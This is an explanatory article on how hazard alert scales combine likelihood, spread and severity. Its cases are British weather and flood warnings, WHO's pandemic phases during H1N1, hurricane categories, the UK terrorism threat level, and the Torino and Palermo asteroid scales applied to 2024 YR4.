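# Alert scales that put likelihood, spread and severity into one number

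## What an alert level measures

An alert level is one value on a short ordered scale that an authority publishes to tell people how serious a hazard is or what to do about it. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, grades its warnings yellow, amber and red. Similarly, the World Health Organization has numbered the phases of a pandemic, astronomers rate asteroids that might hit the Earth, and AI developers sort their models into tiers by what the models can do. Each scale reduces a complicated situation to a digit, a word or a colour, which people then act on without having seen the underlying evidence.

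Authorities use levels to trigger action, to inform the public and to compare events. The trigger can be a fixed threshold. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement*, the daily flood forecast for England and Wales, goes onto Resilience Direct, a website that emergency planners share, only when the overall risk reaches yellow. Levels are less closely tied to what the public does. The Met Office's *When and why do we issue weather warnings* advises people to check the forecast on yellow and to change vulnerable plans on amber. The Met Office reports that 83% of people took action because of the amber warnings for Storm Floris. For comparison, the flood forecasters print an arrow under each day's map to show whether the risk has risen or fallen since the last issue, and anyone can compare this week's amber storm with last month's yellow one.

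### Likelihood, spread, severity and confidence

Likelihood is the probability that a stated event happens within a stated time. Leaving either vague causes trouble even in a rain forecast. The US National Weather Service defines "probability of precipitation" as the chance of a measurable amount at any given point in the forecast area during a specified period. According to an explainer from McGill University, a 60% chance of rain does not mean that rain will fall on 60% of the area or for 60% of the time.

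Spread is how many people or how large an area a hazard reaches. Severity is how much harm it does where it strikes. Confidence is how good the evidence behind a judgment is, not how probable the event is.

Suppose forecasters put the chance of a freeze in a small town tonight at 30%, based on good readings from local thermometers. They expect ice on the pavements of three hilly streets, where people who slip would mostly bruise themselves. If the sky clears and the chance rises to 80%, only the likelihood has changed. If instead afternoon rain has soaked the whole town, the chance is still 30% and the injuries would still be bruises, but the spread is greater because ice would cover every street. If the three streets turn out to contain the town's sheltered housing, the severity is greater because the same ice would break hips. If the thermometers fail, the forecasters may still say 30%,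 using the regional average for such nights, but they would be less confident, and one new reading could move the estimate to 5% or 90%.

Official categories rarely separate these properties so clearly. The Met Office, for example, combines spread and severity into "impact". In the ice table of its *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?*, minor impact means a few transport routes with ice on some untreated surfaces, moderate impact brings some injuries from slips and falls, and extreme impact means sudden black ice across whole communities with a widespread risk to life. Spread and severity rise together across the columns, which is reasonable for most weather but leaves no obvious column for a hazard that is lethal on one street or a mild nuisance to a million people.

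The same weather can cause both kinds of harm. In October 2026 the storms Austen and Boelo cut the power to 838,700 properties, according to LBC's *Fresh weather warnings as more strong winds and heavy rain* (2026), and falling trees killed two men. By 8 a.m. on the Monday, about 39,000 customers were still without electricity. The power cuts had very wide spread but modest severity for most households, while the falling trees had little spread but the highest severity.

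Confidence and likelihood are even easier to confuse. The Met Office's *How are weather warnings categorised?* explains the warning colours by impact and likelihood, but describes likelihood as "the level of confidence forecasters have" that the weather will affect people. In *Amber warning issued as Storm Austen approaches*, the Met Office's deputy chief forecaster Chris Bulmer said the warning had been raised because of increasing confidence in disruptive winds. He presumably meant that such winds had become more probable. But better evidence can also raise confidence while making an event less probable, as when it becomes clear that a storm will miss an area, and the warning should then be lowered.

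The data format that many warning services share also confuses certainty with likelihood. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) sets the technical standard, and the World Meteorological Organization's guide, *CAP Alert Elements*, lists the permitted entries. The format records severity and "certainty" in separate fields, a distinction that a single colour loses. But the certainty field records likelihood, because "Likely" means a probability of at least 50% and "Possible" means less than 50%. The Flood Forecasting Centre's glossary separates the two, defining likelihood as the chance of something happening and using confidence, graded low, medium or high, only to qualify the forecast. However, only likelihood and impact determine the Centre's colour, so the colour alone doesn't show the forecast's confidence grade.

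### Ranks without distances

Alert levels form an ordinal scale, so one can rank them but cannot meaningfully add, multiply or average them. The term comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, and the classic example in Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, is the hardness of minerals. A geologist can number minerals from softest to hardest by testing which mineral scratches which, but the numbers don't measure how much harder one mineral is than another. Any other numbers in the same order would work just as well.

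The step from 2 to 3 on an alert scale need not equal the step from 3 to 4. The National Weather Service's list of wind terms shows this, because it gives the wind speeds for each term. If the terms are numbered upwards from "breezy" as 1, level 2 ("windy") covers 20 to 30 mph, level 3 ("very windy") covers 30 to 40, level 4 (which includes "strong" and "damaging" winds) covers 40 to 73, and level 5 ("hurricane force") covers 74 and above. The middle of level 3 is 10 mph above the middle of level 2, but the middle of level 4 is more than 21 mph above the middle of level 3. The force of wind grows with the square of its speed, so the gap in damage is wider still. Most alert scales don't list such figures, and a reader who sees only 2, 3 and 4 will naturally assume even steps.

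Averages are affected most, because they depend on the numbers used to label the levels. Suppose three districts in the north stand at levels 1, 1 and 4 on some scale, and three in the south at 2, 2 and 3. The northern average is 2 and the southern average is 2.33, so the south looks worse. If the top level is relabelled 10 instead of 4, the order of the levels doesn't change, but the northern average rises to 4 and the north looks worse. The medians are 1 for the north and 2 for the south under either labelling. Stevens did not want to ban averages of ranks, since they often lead to fruitful results in practice, but he warned that they go wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. When the top level is open-ended, the steps can be very unequal.

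### Expected loss and two hazards

If ranks are too coarse, one alternative is to compute a proper quantity first and then divide it into levels. The usual candidate is expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by the size of the loss.

Hazard A has a probability of 0.5 of occurring in the coming year and would kill 2 people. Hazard B has a probability of 0.001 and would kill 1,000.

- Hazard A: 0.5 × 2 = 1
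- Hazard B: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1

Both have an expected loss of 1, so a scale built on expected loss gives them the same level, however many levels it has.

They differ in almost every other way. If the odds stay the same from year to year, A is nearly certain to strike at least once in ten years, while B has about a 1% chance of doing so. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is 1 life a year for A and about 32 for B. A town of a thousand people could survive A for generations, but B would wipe it out in a single strike.

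The expected loss of 1 is also much more certain for hazard A than for hazard B. A century of records would contain about fifty strikes of A, enough to estimate its probability fairly well. The same records would most likely contain no strikes of B, whether its true probability were 0.001 (a 90% chance of no strikes) or 0.005 (a 61% chance). If it were 0.005, B's expected loss would be 5.

There is still a case for treating A and B alike. Each would kill about a thousand people on average over a thousand years, and a national government that faces many independent hazards and wants to save as many lives as it can per pound has some reason to care mainly about the average.

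However, Kaplan and Garrick, two engineers who worked on the safety of nuclear reactors and similar systems, thought the average was a poor definition of risk. They wrote in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) that "probability times consequence" equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap, and that these are "clearly not the same thing at all". They proposed defining risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence. The list can be plotted as a curve that shows, for every size of loss, the chance of losing at least that much. For hazard A, the curve stays at 0.5 up to a loss of 2 and then drops to zero. For hazard B, it stays at 0.001 up to a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is the average calculated from the curve, but Kaplan and Garrick held that the curve itself is the risk. Since people may be unsure which curve is right, their full definition is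 a family of curves.

An alert level has to be simple enough to show on something like a road sign, so it leaves out some detail about the risk. The detail is lost in stages. The fullest description in common use is what Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes as the probability distribution of the outcomes. Averaging reduces the distribution to one number, and dividing the range of possible averages into bands reduces that number to a rank.

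### Many situations, one value

Every scale of this kind assigns the same value to many different situations. Evaluating one means finding out which differences it discards and whether the people who rely on it need them.

Forecasters can get a rain probability by multiplying the chance that rain arrives by the share of the area that would get wet. In an explainer from the broadcaster Discovery, a forecaster who is certain that rain will cover 40% of the area announces a 40% chance of rain, and so does one who is 50% sure of rain that would cover 80% of it. The difference doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the chance of getting wet at any one spot is 40% in both cases, but it matters a lot to the manager of a chain of outdoor markets across the area. In the first case two markets in five will certainly be rained off, while in the second there is an even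 chance that none will. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, uses different words for uncertainty and for area at the same percentages, so a forecaster there can convey some of the information lost in the multiplication.

Flood colours lose more information. The Flood Forecasting Centre's guide, updated in April 2026, rates likelihood and impact on four steps each and sorts the sixteen combinations into four colours: six green, five yellow, four amber and one red. Yellow can mean that minor flooding is probable, that significant flooding is possible, or that a severe flood is conceivable but not expected. The Centre warns that each of these might call for a different response, and asks users to look at the combination before the colour. Two of them appeared together on 24 January 2026, when the headline of the Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement* (2026) put significant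 surface water flooding, "possible but not expected", and probable minor river flooding under a single overall level, low.

British weather warnings also combine likelihood and severity into one colour. According to *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (2023), the public typically receives these warnings without explicit information about either, so a likely minor event and an unlikely severe one can have the same colour. The Met Office does show the underlying combination, but readers have to look for it under "Further details".

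In October 2026 the Met Office and the flood agencies moved to a shared grid with new names for the impact levels. According to *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* (Lattimore, Millard and colleagues, 2026), they did so because several bodies were using and communicating similar grids in different ways, and storms such as Bert had shown the need for consistency. The change should help people who read warnings from more than one body, but yellow is as ambiguous as before. The Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* still tells readers to open each yellow warning to find out which sort of situation it covers.

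### Four ways to produce a level

The four common ways to set an alert level are to measure one quantity, multiply two, read a grid, or take the worst of several. The combining rule is the procedure that turns two or more measurements into one level. The levels that hazards A and B get depend on the method.

The simplest alert level measures one quantity, and the choice of quantity determines how hazards rank. Hazard A ranks far above hazard B by likelihood but far below it by loss.

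Multiplying gives both the same score because it allows compensation, meaning that a low score on one measure can offset a high score on another. Here, B's tiny probability fully offsets its thousand deaths.

A grid, or risk matrix, has likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and its designers assign a level to each cell. Suppose A counts as a medium likelihood of a minor impact and B as a very low likelihood of a severe one. On the April 2026 flood grid both are yellow, so they tie again, but only because the designers gave those two cells the same colour. If they had made B's cell amber, B would rank higher. Unlike multiplication, a grid can also limit how far one factor can make up for the other. On the flood grid a severe impact is always at least yellow, however unlikely it is, and a minimal impact never rises above green, however certain it is.

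The worst-criterion rule sets the level by the single highest-scoring measurement. If the same two hazards are scored from 1 to 4 on each axis, A gets 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and B gets 1 and 4. The rule puts A at level 3 and B at level 4, because a low score on one axis can't offset a high score on the other. Applying the rule to likelihood also has an absurd result, since drizzle that is certain to fall would reach the top of the scale. The rule makes more sense for combining several kinds of harm or several events. The Flood Forecasting Centre uses it for events, so when a forecast contains several possible floods, the headline gives the highest risk among them. An amber headline can therefore mean amber in one district or in forty, and readers have to look at the maps above it to find out which.

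## Scales that measure only one quantity

An alert level that measures only one quantity doesn't require anyone to decide how much a low likelihood should offset a high death toll. People can still misread it, because they tend to take the highest level of any alert scale to mean the greatest danger. In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) put a mostly mild influenza at the highest of its six pandemic phases, which were based on spread, and it was still defending the decision a year later.

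### The six pandemic phases

An influenza pandemic begins when an animal flu virus to which most people have no immunity starts to pass readily from person to person. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009) divided the process into phases. In phases 1 to 3 the virus circulates mainly in animals and causes at most scattered human cases or small clusters. The upper three phases had these definitions:

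- **Phase 4:** WHO has verified that the virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community.
- **Phase 5:** The same virus has caused sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region.
- **Phase 6:** It has also caused them in at least one country in another WHO region.

Phases 5 and 6 depend on how many countries and WHO regions have sustained outbreaks, which is a crude measure of spread. WHO divides the world into six regions, one of which is the Americas. Under these definitions, a virus could infect fifty million people in Brazil and the United States and the alert would stay at phase 5, while small but persistent outbreaks in Spain, Portugal and Morocco would raise it to phase 6.

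None of the definitions mentions deaths or hospital admissions. WHO planned to grade severity separately as mild, intermediate or severe, using measures such as the case fatality rate (the share of people with the disease who die of it). The pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 would all have reached phase 6, but their severity differed widely. The same guidance lists an estimated case fatality rate of 2–3% and 20 to 50 million deaths for the 1918 pandemic, compared with rates below 0.2% and 1 to 4 million deaths each for the other two.

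WHO also rated the probability of a pandemic as "medium to high" in phase 4 and "high to certain" in phase 5, but cautioned that the phases corresponded only loosely to pandemic risk. A step up the scale could therefore mean either that a pandemic was more likely or that one had already spread to more of the world.

### Phase 6 and the severity of H1N1

Laboratories confirmed the first human infections with a new H1N1 virus, popularly known as swine flu, in April 2009. On 27 April, WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, raised the alert from phase 3 to phase 4. Chan (2009) explained in *Statement by WHO Director-General, Dr Margaret Chan* that the change meant a pandemic had become more likely. WHO raised the alert to phase 5 within days.

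WHO could not declare phase 6 until there were sustained outbreaks outside the Americas. According to CIDRAP's *WHO declares pandemic of novel H1N1 virus* (2009), signs of community transmission were growing in Australia, Chile and the United Kingdom. Chile is in the same WHO region as Mexico and the United States, so only the Australian and British outbreaks counted toward the definition. Chan declared phase 6 on 11 June.

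UN News (2009) reported that by that morning WHO had counted 28,774 confirmed cases in 74 countries and 144 deaths. The deaths were 0.5% of the cases, but that is a poor guide to the true fatality rate, since laboratories confirm only some infections and some of the patients were still ill. WHO's *What is phase 6?* (2009) called the overall severity "moderate", which is not one of the three grades in WHO's own guidance. Most patients were recovering without medical care, and national levels of severe illness looked similar to those of a local flu season.

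On the day of the pandemic declaration, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told reporters plainly that the new level formally recorded how far the disease had spread and was not in itself a reason for alarm, according to UN News' *Ban stresses preparedness as UN declares global flu pandemic* (2009). But the level was six, the highest on the scale, and that number circulated separately from the explanation.

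In June 2009, nobody could have reliably graded the severity of the H1N1 pandemic. *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), which contains an outside expert committee's review of the response for WHO, describes how alarming the early hospital data were. Of 899 patients admitted in Mexico between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August, the US president's science advisers described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint of that range was about five times the estimate researchers made after the pandemic, which implies an estimate of roughly 12,000 deaths.

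Even by the final figures, "mild" doesn't fully describe the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. People under 65 accounted for 87% of the American deaths, while in an ordinary flu season the frail elderly account for more than 90%. The risk of death was seven times that of a typical season for children and twelve times for working-age adults. A single severity grade would have had to combine a modest death toll with an unusually young group of victims.

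Keiji Fukuda, WHO's flu expert, gave practical reasons for leaving severity out of the phases. He said that severity is hard to define and harder to measure quickly, that it varies widely between populations, and that outbreaks often look different at the start than at the end (IP-Watch, *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response*, 2010). These are decent reasons to base a trigger on spread, which health agencies can observe early, but weaker reasons to publish that trigger as the headline number.

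### What the declaration set off

Phase 6 committed some governments to spend money. Declaring phase 6 automatically activated contracts with drug companies for vaccine production, according to IP-Watch's *WHO lashes out as Council of Europe preps hearing on flu pandemic* (2010). The review committee said only that phase 6 would trigger some of the manufacturers' advance-purchase agreements.

The phase mattered less for developing the vaccine. Under WHO's guidance, switching factories from seasonal to pandemic vaccine was a separate decision from any phase change. WHO and its partners had the first candidate vaccine viruses ready within 32 days of the emergency declaration in late April, before phase 6.

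The move from phase 5 to phase 6 also mattered less than one might expect for national plans, which 74% of countries had when the pandemic began. WHO asked countries to carry out these plans in both phases, IBTimes' *WHO guidance to countries on flu pandemics* reported. When WHO announced phase 6, it advised countries to adapt their plans to a pandemic of moderate severity, according to its *Influenza A (H1N1)* (2009).

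Planners probably tied vaccine purchases to the number of regions where a virus was spreading because they had spent a decade preparing for a different virus, the bird flu H5N1. It killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed between people. If it had begun to spread easily, the pandemic would almost certainly have been severe, so a level based on spread alone would have been a good enough signal to buy vaccine. The assumption that a widespread virus would also be severe failed with H1N1, which spread easily but was mild in most people.

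### The dispute over the definition

Until 4 May 2009, a page on WHO's website described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the phrase that day, after a CNN reporter asked about it, and did not announce the change. Five weeks later it declared a pandemic that had by then killed 144 people. Critics concluded that WHO had dropped severity from the definition to make the declaration possible, and a motion before the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe expressed concern that drug companies had influenced health agencies to promote their products.

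WHO's *The international response to the influenza pandemic* (2010) answered that the phrase described a likely scenario if H5N1 began to spread among people, and "was never a formal definition". WHO had published three formal definitions, in 1999, 2005 and 2009. It finalised the last in February 2009, before anyone knew of the new virus. WHO also said that it had never required a set level of severity.

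The review committee accepted most of this in 2011. After interviewing staff, advisers and industry representatives and reading internal documents, it found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It also found that WHO had delayed phase 6 until the evidence of sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to trigger contracts. But the committee said that WHO, which had proposed the review, had "invited suspicion" by changing web pages without notice and by keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret until August 2010. Five of those advisers had declared potential conflicts of interest, but WHO judged none serious enough to exclude them.

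The committee's criticisms of the scale matter more here than the argument over wording, because phase 6 would have covered both the 1918 and 2009 pandemics even if WHO had never changed its website. The committee faulted WHO for having no consistent, measurable way to describe severity, and it called the phase structure needlessly complex because it had more stages than distinct responses. It recommended that WHO keep the definition of a pandemic based on spread, measure severity in every flu epidemic so that the method would be ready for the next pandemic, and publish the uncertainty with the estimate.

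WHO later replaced the six phases with four global ones that are not linked to national actions, as WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* explains.

### Hurricane categories

Phase 6 was a high alert level for a hazard that did less harm than people expected, whereas American hurricane warnings often give a low level to storms that do more. The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes by their maximum sustained wind speed, averaged over one minute. Category 1 covers 74 to 95 mph, Category 2 is 96 to 110, Category 3 is 111 to 129, Category 4 is 130 to 156, and Category 5 is 157 mph or higher.

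Wind causes a small share of American hurricane deaths. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes 49% of these deaths to storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore, 27% to rainfall and 8% to wind.

Older versions of the Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale also listed a typical storm surge height and central air pressure for each category. But surge depends so strongly on a storm's size and the shape of the seabed that the category often predicted it badly. The US National Hurricane Center removed the surge heights and pressures in 2010, which made the scale a more accurate measure of wind but left it with no information about surge, the deadliest hazard.

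Hurricane categories are based only on wind speed, so they can understate the harm a storm does. Hurricane Katrina was a Category 3 storm, in the middle of the scale, when it struck in 2005, and flooding from its surge and rain killed over 1,800 people and did $125 billion of damage. Florence came ashore in 2018 as a Category 1, the lowest hurricane rating, and its floods killed 55 people.

A hurricane's category measures only wind, and it does harm mainly because many people read more into it. Mol and colleagues describe an earlier survey of people in the path of Hurricane Sally, which brought around 30 inches of rain as a Category 2 storm in 2020. Several said they typically evacuate only for Category 3 and above, and many said the rain had taken them by surprise.

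### A scale that includes water

Bloemendaal et al. (2021), in *Adequately reflecting the severity of tropical cyclones*, proposed a replacement, the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale. Forecasters would rate wind, surge and rain separately from 1 to 5, with the wind ratings unchanged from Saffir-Simpson, and then combine them:

1. The final category is never lower than the highest of the three ratings.
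2. If two hazards share the same rating and it is 3 or more, the final category is one higher.
3. The final category is 6, the maximum, if two hazards are rated 5, or if two are rated 4 and the third is rated 5.

This is the worst-criterion rule with a supplement for storms that are bad in more than one way. A mild wind can't offset a severe flood. The table applies the rule to five of the invented storms from Mol and colleagues' experiment, each modelled on the combination of hazards in a real storm.

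| Modelled on | Wind | Surge | Rain | Saffir-Simpson category | Category on the new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fran (1996) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Irma (2017) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Katrina (2005) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Florence (2018) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Wilma (2005) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Of the hurricanes that made landfall between 1996 and 2018, 30% would keep their category on the new scale, 39% would rise by one, 22% by two and 9% by three or more. None could fall, because a hurricane's category on the new scale can't be lower than its wind rating.

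After a pilot with 401 people, Mol and colleagues tested whether people would act differently in an online experiment in the autumn of 2024 with 4,000 residents of states on the Gulf and East coasts. The journal accepted their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collected the data. Each participant saw warnings for ten invented hurricanes in random order, either with Saffir-Simpson categories or with the new ones, and either with or without a map. The wind speeds, surge heights and inches of rain were the same under both scales. After each warning, participants named the storm's main hazard, rated how likely they were to leave on a five-point scale and chose precautions for their home.

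The new scale helped participants most in identifying a storm's main hazard. Those who saw it identified the hazard correctly for an average of 3.7 storms out of ten, compared with 1.3 in the Saffir-Simpson group. Both scores are low, partly because the researchers accepted only one answer even when two hazards were about equally bad. With looser marking, the overall average doubled from 2.5 to 5, and the new-scale group still scored higher.

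The effects on behaviour were smaller and went both ways. For the four storms that the new scale rated at least two categories higher, the average intention to evacuate was 4.3 with the new scale and 4.1 with the old one. For the two storms with the same category on both scales, intentions were lower with the new scale, at 2.7 against 3.1, although the researchers had predicted no difference. For the four flood-heavy storms, the new scale made people slightly more likely to choose sandbags, but the difference missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. It made no meaningful difference to window protection for those storms, as the researchers had predicted.

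Mol and colleagues attribute the drop to people finding a low number reassuring. Eight feet of storm surge sounds frightening on its own, but much less so with "Category 2" printed beside it. Fewer evacuations from moderate storms might be a benefit, since needless evacuation also has drawbacks. But one of the two storms was a Category 3, which is often the point at which people decide to leave, and Mol and colleagues say this result needs further study.

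Mol and colleagues conclude that people make better informed and more appropriate decisions with the new scale. The experiment supports "better informed" more firmly than "more appropriate", and it measured intentions about hypothetical storms in a fictional town. It also can't show that the overall number caused the improvement, because the new warnings gave separate categories for wind, surge and rain as well. Participants could identify the main hazard by finding the highest of the three. The Saffir-Simpson group had only the raw measurements and a wind category. A third group, given the three separate categories without an overall one, would have shown whether combining them adds anything.

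### The UK terrorism threat level

Britain's terrorism threat level is explicitly a measure of how likely an attack is. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a government body based at MI5, sets it at one of five levels. Low means an attack is highly unlikely, moderate means possible but not likely, substantial means likely, severe means highly likely, and critical means highly likely in the near future.

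The word "severe" is easy to misread, because it describes how likely an attack is, not how many people it would kill. A probable stabbing would put the country on a higher level than an improbable bombing of a stadium. The scale is also vague about likelihood, because only the top level mentions time and "an attack" can be almost anything.

The level went to critical twice in 2017. The first time was in May, after a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena. The second was in September, after a home-made bomb on a London Underground train at Parsons Green injured dozens of people but killed nobody. The attacks did very different amounts of harm, but in both cases officials thought another might follow soon.

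## Asteroid ratings built from probability and impact energy

Astronomers use the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10, to rate asteroids that might hit the Earth. The rating combines the probability of a collision with the energy it would release, unlike hurricane categories, which leave out a storm's chance of arriving, or Britain's terrorism level, which doesn't cover how many people an attack would kill. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised the scale, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999 at a meeting in Turin (Torino in Italian).

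### The Torino chart

Binzel's chart plots the probability of a collision against the asteroid's kinetic energy in megatons of TNT (Mt), which astronomers estimate from its size, density and speed. Energy represents both severity and spread, since a bigger explosion does worse damage over a wider area. The main boundaries lie at 1, 100 and 100,000 Mt on the energy axis and at 1% and 99% on the probability axis.

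| Probability of collision | 1 to 100 Mt (local destruction) | 100 to 100,000 Mt (regional devastation) | Over 100,000 Mt (global catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 1% to 99% | 3 | 4 or 5 | 7 |
| Under 1% | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1, 2 or 6 |

Sloping lines divide the cells that hold more than one level. Along these lines, an asteroid that is one-tenth as likely to hit needs about thirty times the energy to keep the same level. Higher energy can therefore partly offset lower probability, but the fixed lines at 1% and 99% limit this effect.

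Impact energy alone separates level 3 from 4, 8 from 9 and 9 from 10, while probability alone separates 6 from 7. The boundaries between levels 0 and 1, 1 and 2, and 4 and 5 are sloping lines that depend on both. In the other three steps, one quantity rises while the other falls. A level 3 collision is more probable than a level 2 collision but releases less energy, and a level 6 collision releases more energy than a level 5 collision but is less probable. A level 8 collision is certain but releases at least a thousand times less energy than a level 7 collision.

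The Torino scale gives a 0 to any object with an impact energy under 1 megaton (Mt), however likely it is to hit. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review written for NASA, Borzych (2025) puts the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 at about 0.5 Mt. It damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people, but it would have scored 0 even if astronomers had known for certain that it was coming.

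The estimated probability of an impact shifts with each night's observations. The asteroid's energy doesn't change, although the estimate of it may, so most objects move up and down a single column of the chart. A small asteroid on course to hit the Earth would go through levels 0, 1, 3 and 8, a medium one through 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, and a giant one through 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 10.

The jumps between levels are largest for the biggest asteroids. An asteroid with an energy of 110,000 Mt and an impact probability of 0.93% is at level 2, which officially means no cause for public concern. At 0.94% it is at level 6, a serious threat of global catastrophe, although the danger has barely changed. At 1% it reaches level 7.

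### The Palermo scale

Specialists need finer distinctions than the Torino scale offers, because nearly all possible impactors are at level 0. The European Space Agency (ESA) had 1,743 possible impactors on its list in February 2025, according to its *Newsletter February 2025* (2025).

Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, objected that the Torino scale ignores time, so similar collisions in 90 days and in 90 years get the same score. They also pointed out that its whole-number levels are too coarse to show large differences in risk. In their list of past cases, the asteroid 1997 XF11 once had a 1 in 50,000 chance of a 240,000 Mt impact, and 2000 SG344 had a 1 in 500 chance of a 1.1 Mt impact. Both were at level 1, but the expected energy, which is probability multiplied by impact energy, was about 2,200 times greater for 1997 XF11.

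They proposed the Palermo scale, which compares a possible impact with the ordinary risk from asteroids over the same period:

Palermo value = log₁₀ [P ÷ (f × T)], where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

Here P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and E is its energy in megatons. The background frequency, f, is the average number of impacts per year with at least that much energy. A value of 0 means the predicted impact is as likely as a random one of that size or larger before the same date. A value of −2 means it is 1% as likely, and +2 means it is 100 times as likely.

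The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached its highest impact probability, 3.1%, on 18 February 2025, for a possible collision on 22 December 2032. NASA's monitoring system took its mass to be 220 million kilograms and its speed at impact to be 17 kilometres per second. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The energy is ½ × 220,000,000 × 17,000² joules, or about 7.6 Mt.
2. The background frequency is 0.03 × 7.6^(−0.8), or 0.00592 per year, which is one such impact about every 170 years.
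3. There were 7.84 years left, so the background risk was 0.00592 × 7.84 = 0.0464.
4. The ratio is 0.031 ÷ 0.0464 = 0.67, and its logarithm is −0.18.

NASA's published value was also −0.18. Even at its peak, 2024 YR4 was only about two-thirds as likely to hit Earth as some other asteroid of its size or larger was by the end of 2032.

The Palermo scale is close to a measure of expected energy. It divides an impact's probability by how often impacts at least that large occur. Larger impacts are rarer, so an asteroid with ten times the energy has about 6.3 times the ratio at the same probability. The scale also divides by the waiting time, so the same impact scores about 2.6 higher at 90 days than at 90 years. It has no minimum energy, so a Chelyabinsk-sized impact that was certain to happen in one year would score about +1.3, higher than any real object has scored.

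Chesley and colleagues did not intend the Palermo scale for the public. They thought the features that made the Torino scale awkward for specialists made it better for communicating with a wide audience.

### 2024 YR4 from discovery to level 0

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. NASA, ESA and the Italian centre NEODyS calculate impact probabilities independently. Their first estimates were all around 0.05% and within 20% of each other, but ESA and NEODyS rated the asteroid level 1 and NASA rated it level 0. For an asteroid with about 7.6 Mt of energy, the boundary between those levels is a probability of about 0.056%, so a small difference between the estimates was enough to change the rating. NASA raised its rating to level 1 within days, after more observations.

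The probability continued to rise in January 2025, and on the 27th all three centres agreed that it had passed 1%. This moved 2024 YR4 straight from level 1 to level 3. ESA described it as the first object to score exactly 3.

An impact probability can rise even when the asteroid is going to miss. At first, astronomers know only that it will pass somewhere within a wide region that includes the Earth. As they measure its path more precisely, the region shrinks and the Earth takes up a larger share of it. The probability drops sharply once the region no longer includes the Earth. Howells (2025), in *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*, gave the public this explanation while that asteroid's odds were still rising. The rise is still real, because an asteroid that was going to hit would look the same at that stage.

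The asteroid stayed at level 3 for more than three weeks while NASA's estimate rose from about 1.2% to 3.1%. On the peak day ESA's estimate was 2.8% and NEODyS's was 2.3%, but this time the disagreement did not affect the level. Live Science's *Just the tip of the iceberg* (2025) reported that the estimate then fell quickly, to 1.5% and, on 20 February, to 0.28%, which returned the asteroid to level 1. It was at level 0 by 23 February. The next day NASA told other agencies that the probability was 0.004%.

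The formal responses depended on the asteroid's size and impact probability, not its Torino level. Under rules agreed through the United Nations, the International Asteroid Warning Network must issue a warning when any object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Its notice about 2024 YR4, on 29 January, was the first outside an exercise. A 10-metre asteroid would carry well under 1 Mt, so the rule could trigger a notice to governments about an object at Torino level 0. Separate guidelines suggest planning a space mission when an object is over 50 metres wide and has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years. Although 2024 YR4 appeared to meet them, the space agencies' advisory group decided on 5 February that specific recommendations were premature because telescopes could still follow the asteroid for months.

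ESA advised people speaking to the press to point out that a 1% chance of impact was also a 99% chance of a miss. NASA avoided publishing a map of where the asteroid might land, because the map would leave out the much larger region of space through which it could pass safely. An amateur scientist posted one anyway, and a newspaper published a redrawn version that added several countries. Borzych still found that most outlets reported the small probability accurately. NASA was reviewing an episode in which it had managed much of the communication, but the finding is plausible because the agencies published their estimates as they changed.

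The level itself is still easy to misread. An object at level 3 will most likely miss Earth, and even when the estimated impact probability for 2024 YR4 peaked, the asteroid had about a 97% chance of missing. Yet the Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* says the scale shows "how severe a danger is on its way" and compares it to a hurricane category.

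### The possible impact on the Moon

After observations ruled out a collision with the Earth, the asteroid could still hit the Moon on the same date. By the spring of 2025 the probability of a lunar impact was 3.8%, and in June NASA raised it to 4.3%, higher than it had ever been for the Earth. The Torino scale covers only impacts on the Earth, so the asteroid remained at level 0. NASA's planetary defence office and the warning network had no instructions to monitor lunar impacts.

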